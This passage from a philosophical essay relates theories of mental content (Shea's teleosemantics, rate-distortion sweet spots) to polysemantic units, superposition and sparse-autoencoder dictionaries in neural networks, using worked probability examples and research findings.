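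Shea and Neander disagree because Shea is explaining why the disposition survived, while Neander is explaining what the detector responds to. The philosopher Frances Egan raises a related objection that there are many objective causal relations and Shea chooses among them according to what interests us. Shea replies that his theory specifies which relations matter, and that whether something is a relevant cause does not depend on any observer. This shows that his rule has an objective answer in each case, but not that it is the only reasonable rule. The best argument for Shea's rule is that we use content to explain success, and flies explain the frog's success better than darkness does.

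Some indeterminacy remains even on Shea's theory. He does not think a simple frog's state distinguishes "flying insect" from "flying nutritious object", and he thinks we should expect such indeterminacy in simple systems. Karl Bergman similarly defends "indeterminacy realism", the view that some representations really have indeterminate contents, and argues that this would be no more disastrous than vagueness. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga thinks existing theories fail to solve the problem and offers his own version of teleosemantics, based on explanation.

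For the rabbit, the remaining candidates would include "dog" and "dangerous animal". These differ if a harmless dog visits the garden, but both make B false when the fox causes it. This problem is much smaller than the original one, in which the candidates included thousands of conditions, some of them incompatible.

### Whether information does any work

If function chooses the content, a theory of content may not need information at all. Artiga and Sebastián raise this worry when they discuss the distality problem, which is that mental states tend to correlate most strongly with their nearest causes but to represent distant ones. They suggest that function could solve this problem and conclude that it is unclear whether correlation plays an important role in determining content.

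The best reply is that raising the probability of a dog explains why the rabbit's success was not an accident. A rabbit that hid just as often but at random would hide from only 13 of the 100 dogs and lose about 65 units over 1,000 occasions. The first rabbit gains 299, which is about 363 more. This advantage equals the 5 units at stake multiplied by the 129 occurrences of B and by 0.562, the amount by which B raises the probability of a dog. If B did not raise that probability, the advantage would be zero.

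The calculation does not require the dog's probability to rise more than that of anything else. The larger rise for the retinal pattern instead explains how B carries information about dogs. Artiga and Sebastián are therefore right that the *strongest* correlation does not determine content, but it does not follow that correlation plays no part in determining it.

Mann (2025), in *Quantifying information in structural representations*, makes a similar point about learning. When a sign triggers a behaviour, only the sign's physical properties can affect what happens, but the information it carries explains why the creature learned to act on that sign. In Dretske's terms, the sign is the *triggering cause* of the behaviour and the information is a *structuring cause*.

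Information is also needed to exclude some states. Suppose that a random internal state triggers hiding in the second rabbit. Hiding still helps only when there is a dog, so if the condition for success alone determined what a state represents, this state would represent a dog. On Shea's theory it does not, because the state leaves the probability of a dog unchanged.

Egan objects that if the correlations explain the behaviour, we don't need to mention content. Shea answers that the correlations can explain how an animal reliably produces an outcome, but not why that outcome counts as a success. The psychologist Randy Gallistel objects that mere probability raising is too weak a relation for a theory of content. Shea replies that it can be weak because the link to task functions rules out so many of the raised conditions.

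### Martínez's alternative

Martínez, in *Representations are Rate-Distortion Sweet Spots*, thinks philosophers turn too quickly to resources outside information theory because they use only a small part of it. They compare the probability of a state of the world before and after a signal, but information theory also studies how a sender compresses a message to fit a limited channel and how a receiver reconstructs it.

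The *rate* of a channel is the number of bits it can carry per use. The *distortion* is how much the reconstruction differs from the original. One simple measure of distortion is the fraction of digits that are wrong. If the original is 010011 and the reconstruction is 100010, three of the six digits are wrong, so the distortion is 0.5. *Rate-distortion theory* gives the lowest rate at which a given average distortion is possible.

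Martínez models a world with two natural kinds, such as two species of predator, each present half the time. Each kind has one central property and four others, and each of the four matches the central one with probability 0.95. The sender has only 2 bits to report all ten properties. It can use one bit for each kind, setting it to 1 if most of that kind's properties are present. The receiver then assumes that all five are present if the bit is 1 and that all five are absent if it is 0.

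With this strategy, the receiver gets only about 4% of the properties wrong using 2 bits, compared with half if it had no signal. Removing the remaining errors would take about 2.3 more bits. Martínez calls a point like this, after which extra bits suddenly become much less useful, a *sweet spot*. A single coin toss has no sweet spot, because errors fall smoothly with each extra fraction of a bit.

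On his proposal, a signal is a representation if the system it belongs to has a sweet spot and the signal is part of a strategy that operates near it. Skyrms's vectors would not show whether a signal meets these conditions. The model has four signals and 1,024 possible states of the world, so the vectors contain 4,096 numbers, but none of them reflects distortion.

The proposal answers the ubiquity charge well, since many states that raise probabilities are not part of any such strategy. It also explains why natural kinds are good candidates for content, without simply requiring that contents be natural kinds. But it depends on how we measure distortion, and that depends on which properties matter to the receiver. Martínez shows that if the receiver cares about only one property of each kind, the sweet spot disappears. He also accepts that functions have a role in a complete theory of representation.

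The model doesn't settle distality either, because it takes as given the properties that the sender reports. A dog in the garden has many correlated features and produces many correlated features on the retina. We could model either set as the source, and each might have a sweet spot. To explain why B is about dogs and not retinas, we would still have to say why errors about dogs are the ones that count.

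### Creatures without a history

If content depends on the past, two creatures that are identical now can differ in what they represent. In the usual example, from the philosopher Donald Davidson, an exact physical copy of a person, called Swampman, comes into existence by chance. Evolutionary theories imply that none of Swampman's states represents anything, although he behaves just as the original person would.

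Shea accepts this for the moment of Swampman's creation. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) explains that Shea's theory allows Swampman's states to acquire content once he begins to interact with the world and feedback stabilizes some of his behaviour. If a rabbit came into existence by chance and hiding helped it survive a few visits from a dog, its B state could soon represent a dog, even before any descendants had evolved.

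The probability-raising account makes this result easier to accept. The new rabbit's state can raise the probability of a dog before any history of success, which explains why its first attempts at hiding tend to work. A similar case was a problem for Millikan's use-set threshold, which made information itself depend on past use. On Shea's theory, the state carries information from the start, and only its content depends on a history of success.

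Some philosophers try to remove the delay by defining functions without history. Bence Nanay ties a trait's function to what it would contribute to fitness in similar circumstances, so the new rabbit's state could have content immediately. Hundertmark (2023), in *The Dilemma of Ahistorical Teleosemantics*, argues that all such theories face a dilemma, and focuses on those of Nanay and Timothy Schroeder. Content might also change too easily. If the garden's owner built a wall that no dog could cross, hiding might no longer help the rabbit in any sufficiently similar circumstances, and B could immediately stop representing dogs. On a historical theory, B would still represent a dog, and every occurrence of it behind the wall would be a false alarm.

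## Network units that respond to several unrelated things

In the garden example, B raises the probability of a fox but raises the probability of a dog much more, and the puzzle is to explain why B is about the dog. Some units in artificial neural networks respond to several unrelated things, none of which seems to be favoured as the dog is.

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as an image, through layers of simple units, often called neurons. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights set during training and adds up the results. In many networks, a function called a ReLU then replaces any negative total with zero. The unit's output is its *activation*, and we say the unit fires when its activation is high. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network seems to encode, such as the presence of a cat's face. A unit is *polysemantic* if it responds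 to several unrelated features.

### A unit for cats and cars

The best-known example is unit 4e:55 of InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) reports that the unit responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars, and cat legs. Olah and colleagues also generated images that activate it strongly. These contain eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no sign of a common property. *What are polysemantic neurons* explains how to test whether such a unit detects one property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. A sleekness detector should also respond to snakes and ferrets, but in experiments, units of this kind responded only to the cats and cars.

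*Disentangling Neuron Representations* (2023) describes a unit that responds most to peacocks and vans, and another that responds most to toilet paper rolls and the faces of one breed of dog. Language models seem to have many such units too. According to *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, GPT-4 wrote short explanations of about 307,000 neurons in the older language model GPT-2, but these captured more than half of the variation for only 5,203 neurons. The rest do not necessarily all respond to several unrelated things, since some may not follow any describable pattern.

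Lists of what activates a unit most strongly are fairly weak evidence by themselves. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2021 finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues that people see coherent patterns in such lists about as often for random combinations of units as for single units. People can also miss a real pattern. A reader commenting on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* imagines a unit that tracks entropy. Someone who knew little thermodynamics would think the unit responded sometimes to heat and sometimes to the mixing of gases, and so was polysemantic.

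A unit can also respond to several cases without being polysemantic. Olah and colleagues found one that responds to dog heads facing either left or right, which earlier units detect separately. They count this as a single feature, although "dog head facing left or dog head facing right" is as much a disjunction as "cat face or car front". The probabilities alone cannot explain the difference. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) want "cat" and "car" to count as features but not a mixture of the two, so their working definition of a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They admit that this is slightly circular. It also works much like the restriction to natural kinds, because it excludes the disjunction regardless of how probable the unit makes it.

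### How mixing changes the probabilities

Suppose that 2% of images contain a cat's face, 3% contain the front of a car, and none contains both. A neuron fires with probability 0.8 for a cat face, 0.7 for a car front, and 0.01 for anything else. Its overall probability of firing is 0.016 + 0.021 + 0.0095, or 0.0465. A second neuron fires with probability 0.8 for a cat face and 0.01 for anything else, so its overall probability of firing is 0.0258.

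| | Cat face | Car front | Cat face or car front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Mixed neuron: posterior | 0.344 | 0.452 | 0.796 |
| Mixed neuron: ratio | 17.2 | 15.1 | 15.9 |
| Mixed neuron: difference | 0.324 | 0.422 | 0.746 |
| Cat neuron: posterior | 0.620 | 0.012 | 0.632 |
| Cat neuron: ratio | 31.0 | 0.39 | 12.6 |
| Cat neuron: difference | 0.600 | −0.018 | 0.582 |

For the cat neuron, the ratio and the difference both select "cat face", though the difference does so narrowly. For the mixed neuron, the ratio selects "cat face" and the difference selects the disjunction. If we exclude the disjunction and choose the higher posterior, we get "car front". A posterior cutoff of 0.5 admits only the disjunction.

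Correlation shows the change most clearly. In the garden, B correlated slightly better with "dog" than with "dog or fox". The cat neuron has a correlation of 0.70 with "cat face" and 0.43 with the disjunction. But the mixed neuron has a correlation of 0.76 with the disjunction and only 0.55 with "car front", the disjunct it correlates with more strongly.

The mixed neuron raises the probability of as many conditions as the cat neuron does. An image contains a cat face, a car front or neither, which gives six conditions that might or might not hold, and each neuron raises the probability of three. Both raise the probability of "cat face" and of "cat face or car front". The mixed neuron also raises the probability of "car front", while the cat neuron raises that of "no car front" from 0.97 to 0.988. Polysemanticity therefore removes the margin by which one natural candidate stood out from the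 others, without adding to the number of candidates.

Appealing to function might not restore that margin. Hiding from the fox was useless to the rabbit, so we could treat the fox as a cause of errors. But a network that classifies images has to recognize cars as well as cats, so the unit's responses to both may have been useful in training. If so, the unit is more like the visual state that responds to two colours of ripe fruit than the predator's state that responds to bees and droneflies. A theory based on function could then accept the disjunction as the unit's content, or give the unit two contents.

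### Superposition

One explanation of polysemantic units is that the network encodes more features than it has units. Olah and colleagues found a unit in InceptionV1 that detects cars. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car detector. They called this *superposition* and suggested that it saves units. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together.

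Elhage and colleagues studied superposition in very small networks. The input is a list of feature values, each of which is 0 with some fixed probability and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into fewer dimensions and then approximately reconstructs it. Each feature has a *direction* in the compressed space, and the compressed state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover a feature, the network computes how far the state extends along that feature's direction, adds a constant (the bias), and applies a ReLU.

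With five features and two dimensions, what the network encodes depends on how often the features are absent. When they are usually present, the network gives the two most important features directions at right angles and drops the other three. When each is absent 80% of the time, it encodes four features as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it encodes all five, in directions that point to the corners of a pentagon. These directions overlap, so each feature slightly affects the readings for the others. But few features are present at once, so this interference is rare, and the bias and the ReLU remove much of it. A network without the ReLU never encodes more features than it has dimensions.

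These experiments show that superposition can arise from ordinary training, but Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of the results apply to real networks. Later work has also made researchers more careful about inferring superposition from good performance. Shi and colleagues describe a network that Braun and colleagues trained in 2025 to apply a ReLU to each of 100 features using only 50 hidden units. It outperformed a network that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that it was computing more functions than it had units. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues traced the advantage to additional mixing of features in the training target, and found that the advantage disappeared when they removed the mixing.

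Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the task without this mixing. With the usual squared error, it handled only half of the 100 features. When they penalized large errors more heavily, it handled all of them. Each feature used 5 to 7 of the 50 units, and each unit helped with 10 to 12 features.

### Why polysemanticity and superposition can come apart

Shi and colleagues define superposition by two requirements. The features' directions must overlap, meaning they are not all at right angles to each other, and a single decoding method must be able to recover every feature to a chosen accuracy. Neither requirement concerns what individual units respond to.

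A unit can be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose a layer has two units, one for cats and one for cars, and we rotate the two features' directions by 45 degrees. One unit's activation is then 0.71 times the sum of the two feature values, and the other's is 0.71 times their difference. Both units respond to both features, but the directions are still at right angles. Adding or subtracting the two activations recovers each feature exactly, up to a constant factor.

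Training can produce polysemantic units even when a network has enough units to give each feature its own. Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found this in simple models. The random initial weights may happen to favour the same unit for several features, and noise, or a penalty that encourages sparse activity, can keep those features on that unit.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds the example of a network that has to multiply two numbers, x and y. It can do this by computing (x + y)²/4 and (x − y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Some of its units will then fire when either number is large, so they will seem polysemantic although the layer encodes only two quantities. The post concedes that it has no concrete demonstration from a real model of polysemanticity without superposition, and its author expects superposition to explain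 a substantial part of what researchers observe. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained network each explanation accounts for.

It is easier to infer polysemanticity from superposition than the reverse. If a layer encodes more features than it has neurons, some neurons must help encode more than one feature. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes a glossary by the researcher Neel Nanda, which accordingly says that superposition in neurons implies polysemanticity.

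Some neurons can still respond to only one feature in a network with superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a version of their network with ten features and five hidden neurons. When each feature was present between about 20% and 50% of the time, the three most important features each had a neuron to themselves, while three others shared the remaining two neurons.

Superposition also does not require neurons in the relevant sense. In the simpler networks that produced the pentagon, we can rotate the compressed space, and the weights with it, without changing the network's behaviour. The features overlap whichever axes we choose, but what each of the two coordinates of the compressed state responds to depends on that choice.

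### Reading five features from two dimensions

A simplified version of the pentagon shows how superposition affects probabilities. Each feature is either on, with a value of 1, or off, and each is on with probability 0.05, independently of the others. To read the first feature, we measure how far the compressed state extends along that feature's direction. Each feature contributes to this reading only when it is on. The first feature contributes 1, the two features at 72 degrees to it contribute 0.309 each, and the two at 144 degrees contribute −0.809 each. A detector fires when the reading is above some cutoff.

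| Condition | Prior | Posterior, cutoff of 0.2 | Posterior, cutoff of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The feature is on | 0.05 | 0.353 | 1 |
| A particular neighbour is on | 0.05 | 0.351 | 0.0502 |
| A particular farther feature is on | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.0001 |
| The feature or a neighbour is on | 0.143 | 1 | 1 |

With a cutoff of 0.2, one neighbour is enough to make the detector fire, so the feature and each of its neighbours have nearly the same posterior after the detector fires. The detector cannot fire unless at least one of the three is on, so their disjunction has a posterior of 1. With a cutoff of 0.7, the two neighbours together cannot make the detector fire, because their readings add up to only 0.618. The feature must then be on whenever the detector fires, which satisfies even Dretske's requirement of a posterior of 1.

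The higher cutoff misses the feature when one of the farther features is also on, unless both neighbours make up for it. The detector still fires on 90% of the occasions when the feature is on. But if each feature were on with probability 0.3, the farther features would interfere more often, and the detector would catch it only 53% of the time. (In the original experiments, features could also be weakly present, and a cutoff of 0.7 would miss many of those cases.)

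A high cutoff does not reduce the number of raised conditions either. Each neighbour's probability still rises slightly, from 0.05 to 0.0502, because the two neighbours occasionally offset the interference from a farther feature. But the feature itself now stands out on the posterior, the ratio and the difference.

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) proves general results of this kind for on/off features. A suitable bias followed by a ReLU recovers exactly which features are on, if few enough are on at once and the directions are sufficiently spread out. Without a limit on how many are on, some arrangements of directions give two different inputs the same compressed state, and no method can tell those inputs apart. The paper's example is three colours, each present to some degree, whose directions lie 120 degrees apart. A dark red and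 a medium salmon have the same compressed state. In the pentagon, having all five features on produces the same state as having none on.

### Neurons, directions and patterns

Polysemanticity makes the problem worse if the *vehicle*, the item that carries the content, has to be a single neuron. It also makes it harder in practice to explain how a network works. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, that single connection stands for 25 possible relations between features.

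However, the vehicle need not be a single neuron, and two polysemantic neurons can together form a pattern that clearly favours one kind of thing. Suppose we add a third neuron to the earlier example, which fires with probability 0.8 for a cat face, 0.7 for a bird and 0.01 for anything else. Birds appear in 3% of images, never together with a cat face or a car front. Suppose also that this neuron and the mixed neuron respond independently given what is in the image. The probability of a cat face is then 0.344 if we know only that one of them has fired, whichever it is, and 0.96 if both have. If only the mixed neuron fires, the probability of a car front is 0.63. On both the ratio and the difference, the joint firing selects "cat face" over any disjunction of the three kinds of thing.

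Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's experiment supports treating such patterns as vehicles. They moved the activation pattern that one feature produced to the neurons the network used for another. In every pair they tested, the network's strongest output switched to the second feature. This is better evidence than a correlation because changing the pattern changed what the network did.

For the competition between cats and cars, superposition seems only to move the trivialization problem from neurons to directions or patterns, provided we have already found the right direction. But a layer with two dimensions has infinitely many directions, and some of them do not single out one feature. In the pentagon, two neighbouring features contribute equally, 0.809 each, to the reading along the direction halfway between them. No cutoff can therefore select just one of them. With a cutoff of 0.7, each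 has a posterior of about 0.51 when the detector fires, and their disjunction is certain. With a cutoff of 0.9, the detector fires only if both are on.

We can prefer the directions at the corners of the pentagon only if we know which features we are looking for, or have some other reason to think that the network relies on those directions. The experimenter chose the features in the toy model, but researchers have to estimate the directions in a real network. They often use sparse autoencoders, which learn a large set of candidate directions from the network's activations. Some of what networks encode may not correspond to single directions. Shi and colleagues cite evidence from language models that some quantities vary along curves and that some concepts span several dimensions.

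A well-chosen direction also leaves the original problem unsolved. A direction that perfectly separated cats from everything else in the training images would still raise the probability of whiskers, fur and a certain arrangement of pixels. Olah and colleagues observe that researchers lack clear language for the difference between an object detector and "a texture detector highly correlated with an object". This is the distality problem, and it arises whether the vehicle is a neuron or a direction.

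### What reads the activation

The two cutoffs for the pentagon apply to the same number. A later unit with a low cutoff would respond to three features, and one with a high cutoff would respond to one. This suggests that we should not ask what the activation is about without asking which later units use it, and how. Olah and colleagues call such later units *clients*. If a client combined the mixed neuron with the neuron for cats and birds to detect cats, a car front that activated the mixed neuron would interfere with that client's detection. For another client that detected cars, the car front would be what the neuron was supposed to respond to.

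How much a reader can recover also depends on the kind of reader. Shi and colleagues consider two features that share one dimension in opposite directions, so the activation is the first value minus the second. If each feature is on 5% of the time, a reader that applies one ReLU to the activation and another to its negative explains about 95% of the variation in each. It fails only when both features are on, because they cancel out. The best linear reader, which can only multiply the activation by a number and add a constant, explains 50%, however rare the features are.

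The gap grows in larger networks. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear reader can recover every combination only if the number of dimensions grows almost with the square of the number of features on at once. A reader that searches for the combination with the fewest features can succeed, under suitable conditions, when the number of dimensions grows only in proportion to that number, apart from a logarithmic factor.

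We should not say that an activation represents whatever some decoder could extract from it, since that would bring back the trivialization problem. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Hänni and colleagues (2024) that shows how serious this would be. If a layer is wide enough and only a few of its on/off inputs are on at once, suitable random weights allow a linear decoder to tell, for any pair of inputs, whether both are on, even though the network was never trained to compute these conjunctions. Shi and colleagues therefore distinguish several levels of claim about a feature. The lowest requires only that some decoder does better with the activation than without it, which is close to requiring that the activation carry information about the feature. A much stronger claim is that the network uses the feature. To support that claim, researchers have to change the feature's encoding and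 see whether the network's behaviour changes as expected.

The view that content depends on *actual* readers is the most plausible of the three. It explains why a neuron can be a poor vehicle for one client and a good one for another, and it fits well with theories based on function, which also appeal to how a system uses its states. But a client that responds to cat faces by way of whiskers treats the two alike unless one appears without the other, so we would still need something like Shea's test to say which of them explains the network's success. The view also implies that a neuron may have no single content if its clients read it differently.

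### Mixed selectivity in the brain

Neuroscientists face a similar question about neurons that respond to several things. Ivanitskiy and colleagues mention a well-known neuron that responded to pictures of the actresses Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow. Both starred in the sitcom *Friends*, so it is easy to suggest a property they share. The neuron might be more like the unit that responds to dog heads facing either way than the unit that responds to cats and cars.

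*Mixed selectivity* is the tendency of some neurons to respond to combinations of the variables in a task, such as which picture an animal sees and which rule it has to follow. Its proposed benefit, which differs from that of superposition, is that it adds dimensions to the population's activity, so a weighted sum of that activity can distinguish more cases. Suppose two neurons have activities x and y, each 0 or 1, and an animal has to respond when exactly one of them is 1. No weighted sum of x and y separates the cases that require a response from those that don't. But if a third neuron responds only when both are 1, its activity is xy, and the weighted sum x + y − 2xy equals 1 when the animal should respond and 0 otherwise.

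Shi and colleagues report that Rigotti and colleagues (2013) found this extra dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex. The estimated number of dimensions reached its maximum after they enlarged the recorded population by resampling. It stayed below the maximum in a simulated population that had the same noise but in which each neuron responded to only one variable.

A neuron like the third one is less of a problem for a theory of content than the neuron for cats and cars. When the third neuron fires, x and y are both certain to be 1, so their conjunction is a good candidate for its content. When the cat-and-car neuron fires, a cat face and a car front both become more probable, but at most one of them can be present.

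Mixing can also make it harder to recover the separate variables. Shi and colleagues describe calculations by Orhan and Ma (2015) in which neurons average their responses to two stimuli. Averaging reduced a reader's accuracy in recovering each stimulus more than halving the strength of the neurons' responses did. Unlike the toy networks, Orhan and Ma's models do not include a reader with a cutoff that removes small amounts of interference. Their stimuli also have some value on every trial, whereas features in superposition are usually absent. Orhan and Ma suggest that mixing may be better suited to tasks in which the animal needs some function of the stimuli rather than the stimuli themselves.

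## Whether learned dictionaries give each vehicle one content

A defender of one content per vehicle could say that the right vehicles are patterns of activity, not single neurons such as the cat-and-car unit. Researchers look for such patterns with sparse autoencoders. If this method produced a single list of patterns, each responding to one thing, we would at least know which patterns a theory of content has to cover. But each pattern would still raise the probability of many conditions.

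### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. Its input is the list of numbers that one layer produces for one token (a word or part of a word). In the language model GPT-2 small, this list usually has 768 numbers.

The autoencoder has a dictionary of items called *latents*, a name Shi and colleagues use because it leaves open whether the items correspond to the network's own features. For each latent, the autoencoder calculates a weighted sum of the input, adds a constant, and sets the result to zero if it is not high enough. The latent is active if this value is above zero. Each latent also has a direction in the original space. The autoencoder multiplies each direction by its latent's value, then adds up the results and a fixed offset to produce an approximate copy of the input.

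Training reduces a loss with two main parts:

loss = squared error of the copy + λ × penalty for active latents

The penalty favours copies that use only a few latents. The researcher chooses the penalty's weight, λ, and the size of the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on GPT-2 small, with between 768 and 98,304 latents. The dictionaries used an average of only 35 to 44 latents for each token.

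The loss doesn't specify what the latents are about, so researchers label them afterwards. They collect the passages that activate a latent most strongly, and a person or a language model describes what the passages have in common. A language model then tries to predict from the description which other passages will activate the latent.

### Whether latents match their labels

A latent can fail to match its label by firing when the labelled property is absent (poor specificity) or by failing to fire on some occasions when the property is present (poor sensitivity). These terms describe when a latent fires, not the shares of entropy used in neuroscience. A latent's strongest activations are some evidence of specificity, but they cannot reveal poor sensitivity, because a list of them omits the passages where the latent should have fired and did not.

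Board games allow a direct test of both, because researchers know the true state of the board. Shi and colleagues describe experiments by Karvonen and colleagues (2024) on a network trained to predict chess moves. Karvonen's team selected latents that indicated some property of the board with at least 95% reliability, and used them to reconstruct the board in new games. The best dictionaries scored 0.85, against 0.98 for linear readers trained with the correct answers, so some latents are specific to real properties. But when each property had to be matched by a single latent, the best score was only 0.48.

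Ordinary text has no such answer key. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, therefore gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write 10 similar ones. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new passages that activate it. They avoided written descriptions of the latent because a poor one could make a good latent look insensitive.

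In a dictionary of about a million latents for the language model Gemma 2 2B, most of the latents tested did well. But of 1,347 latents whose descriptions scored at least 0.9 for predicting activity, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages and 23 on at most a fifth. Flaws in the new passages do not explain these failures. Human judges, who did not know which passages were which, rated 79% of the passages that failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

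Average sensitivity fell from 0.92–0.94 in dictionaries of 65,000 latents to 0.85–0.87 in dictionaries of a million. Tian and colleagues excluded latents that fired too rarely or did not respond to shortened passages, which removed 79% of the latents in the largest dictionaries. The averages therefore cover the more frequent and probably simpler latents.

If a latent labelled "harmful request" fires for only a fifth of harmful requests, some narrower condition probably fits it better. That condition would score higher on the ratio measure, just as "near dog" scored higher than "dog". The label then names only one of the conditions whose probability the latent raises, and we prefer it because it is easy to state.

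### How the items change with the size of the dictionary

Larger dictionaries often replace one latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. Leask and colleagues mention a latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, that a larger dictionary replaced with separate latents for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting need not bring a dictionary closer to the network's real features, because it can lower the loss even when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues report a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) with data that had only two underlying features. For a wide range of penalties, a random dictionary of 1,000 latents had a lower loss than the best dictionary of two.

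The loss can also favour conjunctions. Suppose a network encodes three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with one latent for each colour and each shape has six latents, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with one latent for each combination has nine, only one of which is active. Both can reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the sparsity penalty can favour the larger dictionary, which has a latent for "blue square" but none for "blue".

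In a third effect, *absorption*, a general latent stays inactive when a more specific one is active. Chanin and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 2B that activates on words beginning with S but not on "short", which has its own latent. If the direction for "short" already includes the direction for "begins with S", the autoencoder can reconstruct the activation with one active latent instead of two.

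Suppose that 10% of tokens begin with S and 1% are the word "short". If the general latent fires for every S word except "short", its firing raises the probability of "begins with S" from 0.10 to 1, a ratio of 10 and a difference of 0.90. It also raises the probability of "begins with S and is not 'short'" from 0.09 to 1, a ratio of 11.1 and a difference of 0.91. Both measures are higher for the condition with the exception, although the latent's strongest activations would suggest the simpler label.

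Chanin and colleagues found average absorption rates of up to about 0.35, with higher rates in larger dictionaries, but they tested only the first letters of words. The Matryoshka design, which requires the early part of the dictionary to reconstruct the activations by itself, reduced absorption on this task from 0.49 to 0.05. However, Tian and colleagues found that sensitivity still fell as Matryoshka dictionaries grew.

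Leask and colleagues asked whether a dictionary of any size produces *canonical* units, meaning units that are unique, complete and impossible to divide further. To test completeness, they added latents from larger dictionaries to smaller ones. Many latents that resembled nothing in the smaller dictionary improved its reconstructions of the model's activations, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information.

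To test whether a sparse autoencoder's latents can be divided into parts, researchers trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 latents instead of on the network's activations. The second autoencoder had 2,304 latents, with about four active at a time, and accounted for 55% of the variation in those directions. For example, it broke the direction for Albert Einstein down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with E. Given the descriptions of a latent's parts, a language model picked the right latent from five candidates 73% of the time.

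This shows that the directions have describable parts, but not that the network uses those parts. Einstein's direction might lie close to the direction for scientists because the network treats the two similarly, even if it never builds one from the other. The evidence against completeness is stronger, though it comes from dictionaries far smaller than the largest ones. Leask and colleagues conclude that the choice of dictionary size is subjective and advise researchers to pick the size that suits their task.

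### Agreement between training runs

Even at a fixed size, the latents can depend on the random numbers from which training starts. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in these starting values. They paired up the latents twice, once by the weights that read the input and once by the directions that rebuild it, each time making the matches as close as possible overall. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

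| Network | Latents in each dictionary | Latents shared between two runs |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 32,768 | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | about 131,000 | 30% |

With nine runs on the smaller network, about 35% of the latents in a typical run still appeared in none of the others. Some of these had good descriptions. One latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, but the latent matched to it in another run responded to characters inside longer words.

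Agreement can be much higher. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues compared two dictionaries of 3,072 latents and found that 94% of the latents in one had a close match in the other. Leask and colleagues' test was easier to pass because it compared only the directions and let several latents share a match. Paulo and Belrose also found that agreement increased with smaller dictionaries, longer training, and an older design that penalizes the total activity of the latents instead of keeping a fixed number active.

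Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the latents that reappear across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and preserve the network's predictions. The unstable latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare details of spelling or wording. Together, however, they span a small set of dimensions that does reappear, and different runs divide it into different directions.

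Many of the most useful latents are stable, which limits how much the instability matters, but this doesn't give each of the other latents a single content. If only the shared set of dimensions is reproducible, we could treat the whole set as the vehicle, but it would then encode several things at once, as the cat-and-car unit does.

### Random directions and untrained networks

Doubts about labelling predate the current interest in sparse autoencoders. In a 2021 study of the language model BERT by Bolukbasi and colleagues, people found a pattern in the most strongly activating sentences for 80% of single units and 82% of random directions, but in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. One unit received three confident but incompatible descriptions, each based on sentences from a different collection.

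On a probability-raising account, it is unsurprising that almost any direction can be given a coherent label. Networks tend to give similar activations to similar sentences, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction will have something in common. Being far along the direction then raises the probability of whatever they share, so finding a coherent label is as easy as finding a condition whose probability is raised.

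Automatic scoring has a similar weakness. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) states its conclusion in its title. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Shi and colleagues also report a 2026 experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues kept the network trained but froze parts of the autoencoder at random values, or let its directions change only slightly. These restricted dictionaries scored 0.87 for description quality, compared with 0.90 for normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of changing specific facts, compared with 0.72 for normal ones.

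Some tests do detect the difference. On the chess task, dictionaries for an untrained network scored 0.01 for reconstructing the board, while those for the trained network scored 0.85. Makelov and colleagues found that a dictionary with frozen directions was much worse at controlling how GPT-2 small identifies which person a sentence refers to. So although the controls show that a high score for clear descriptions is poor evidence that a dictionary has found the network's own units, they don't show that trained dictionaries find nothing.

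AccurAccurate reconstruction of a network's activations is not good evidence that a dictionary has found the true directions either. In another experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions. Two common dictionary designs accounted for about 67% of the variation but recovered only 3 of the directions. A third design recovered nearly all of them, but researchers have no list of a real network's true directions to check designs against.

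### Choosing vehicles as well as contents

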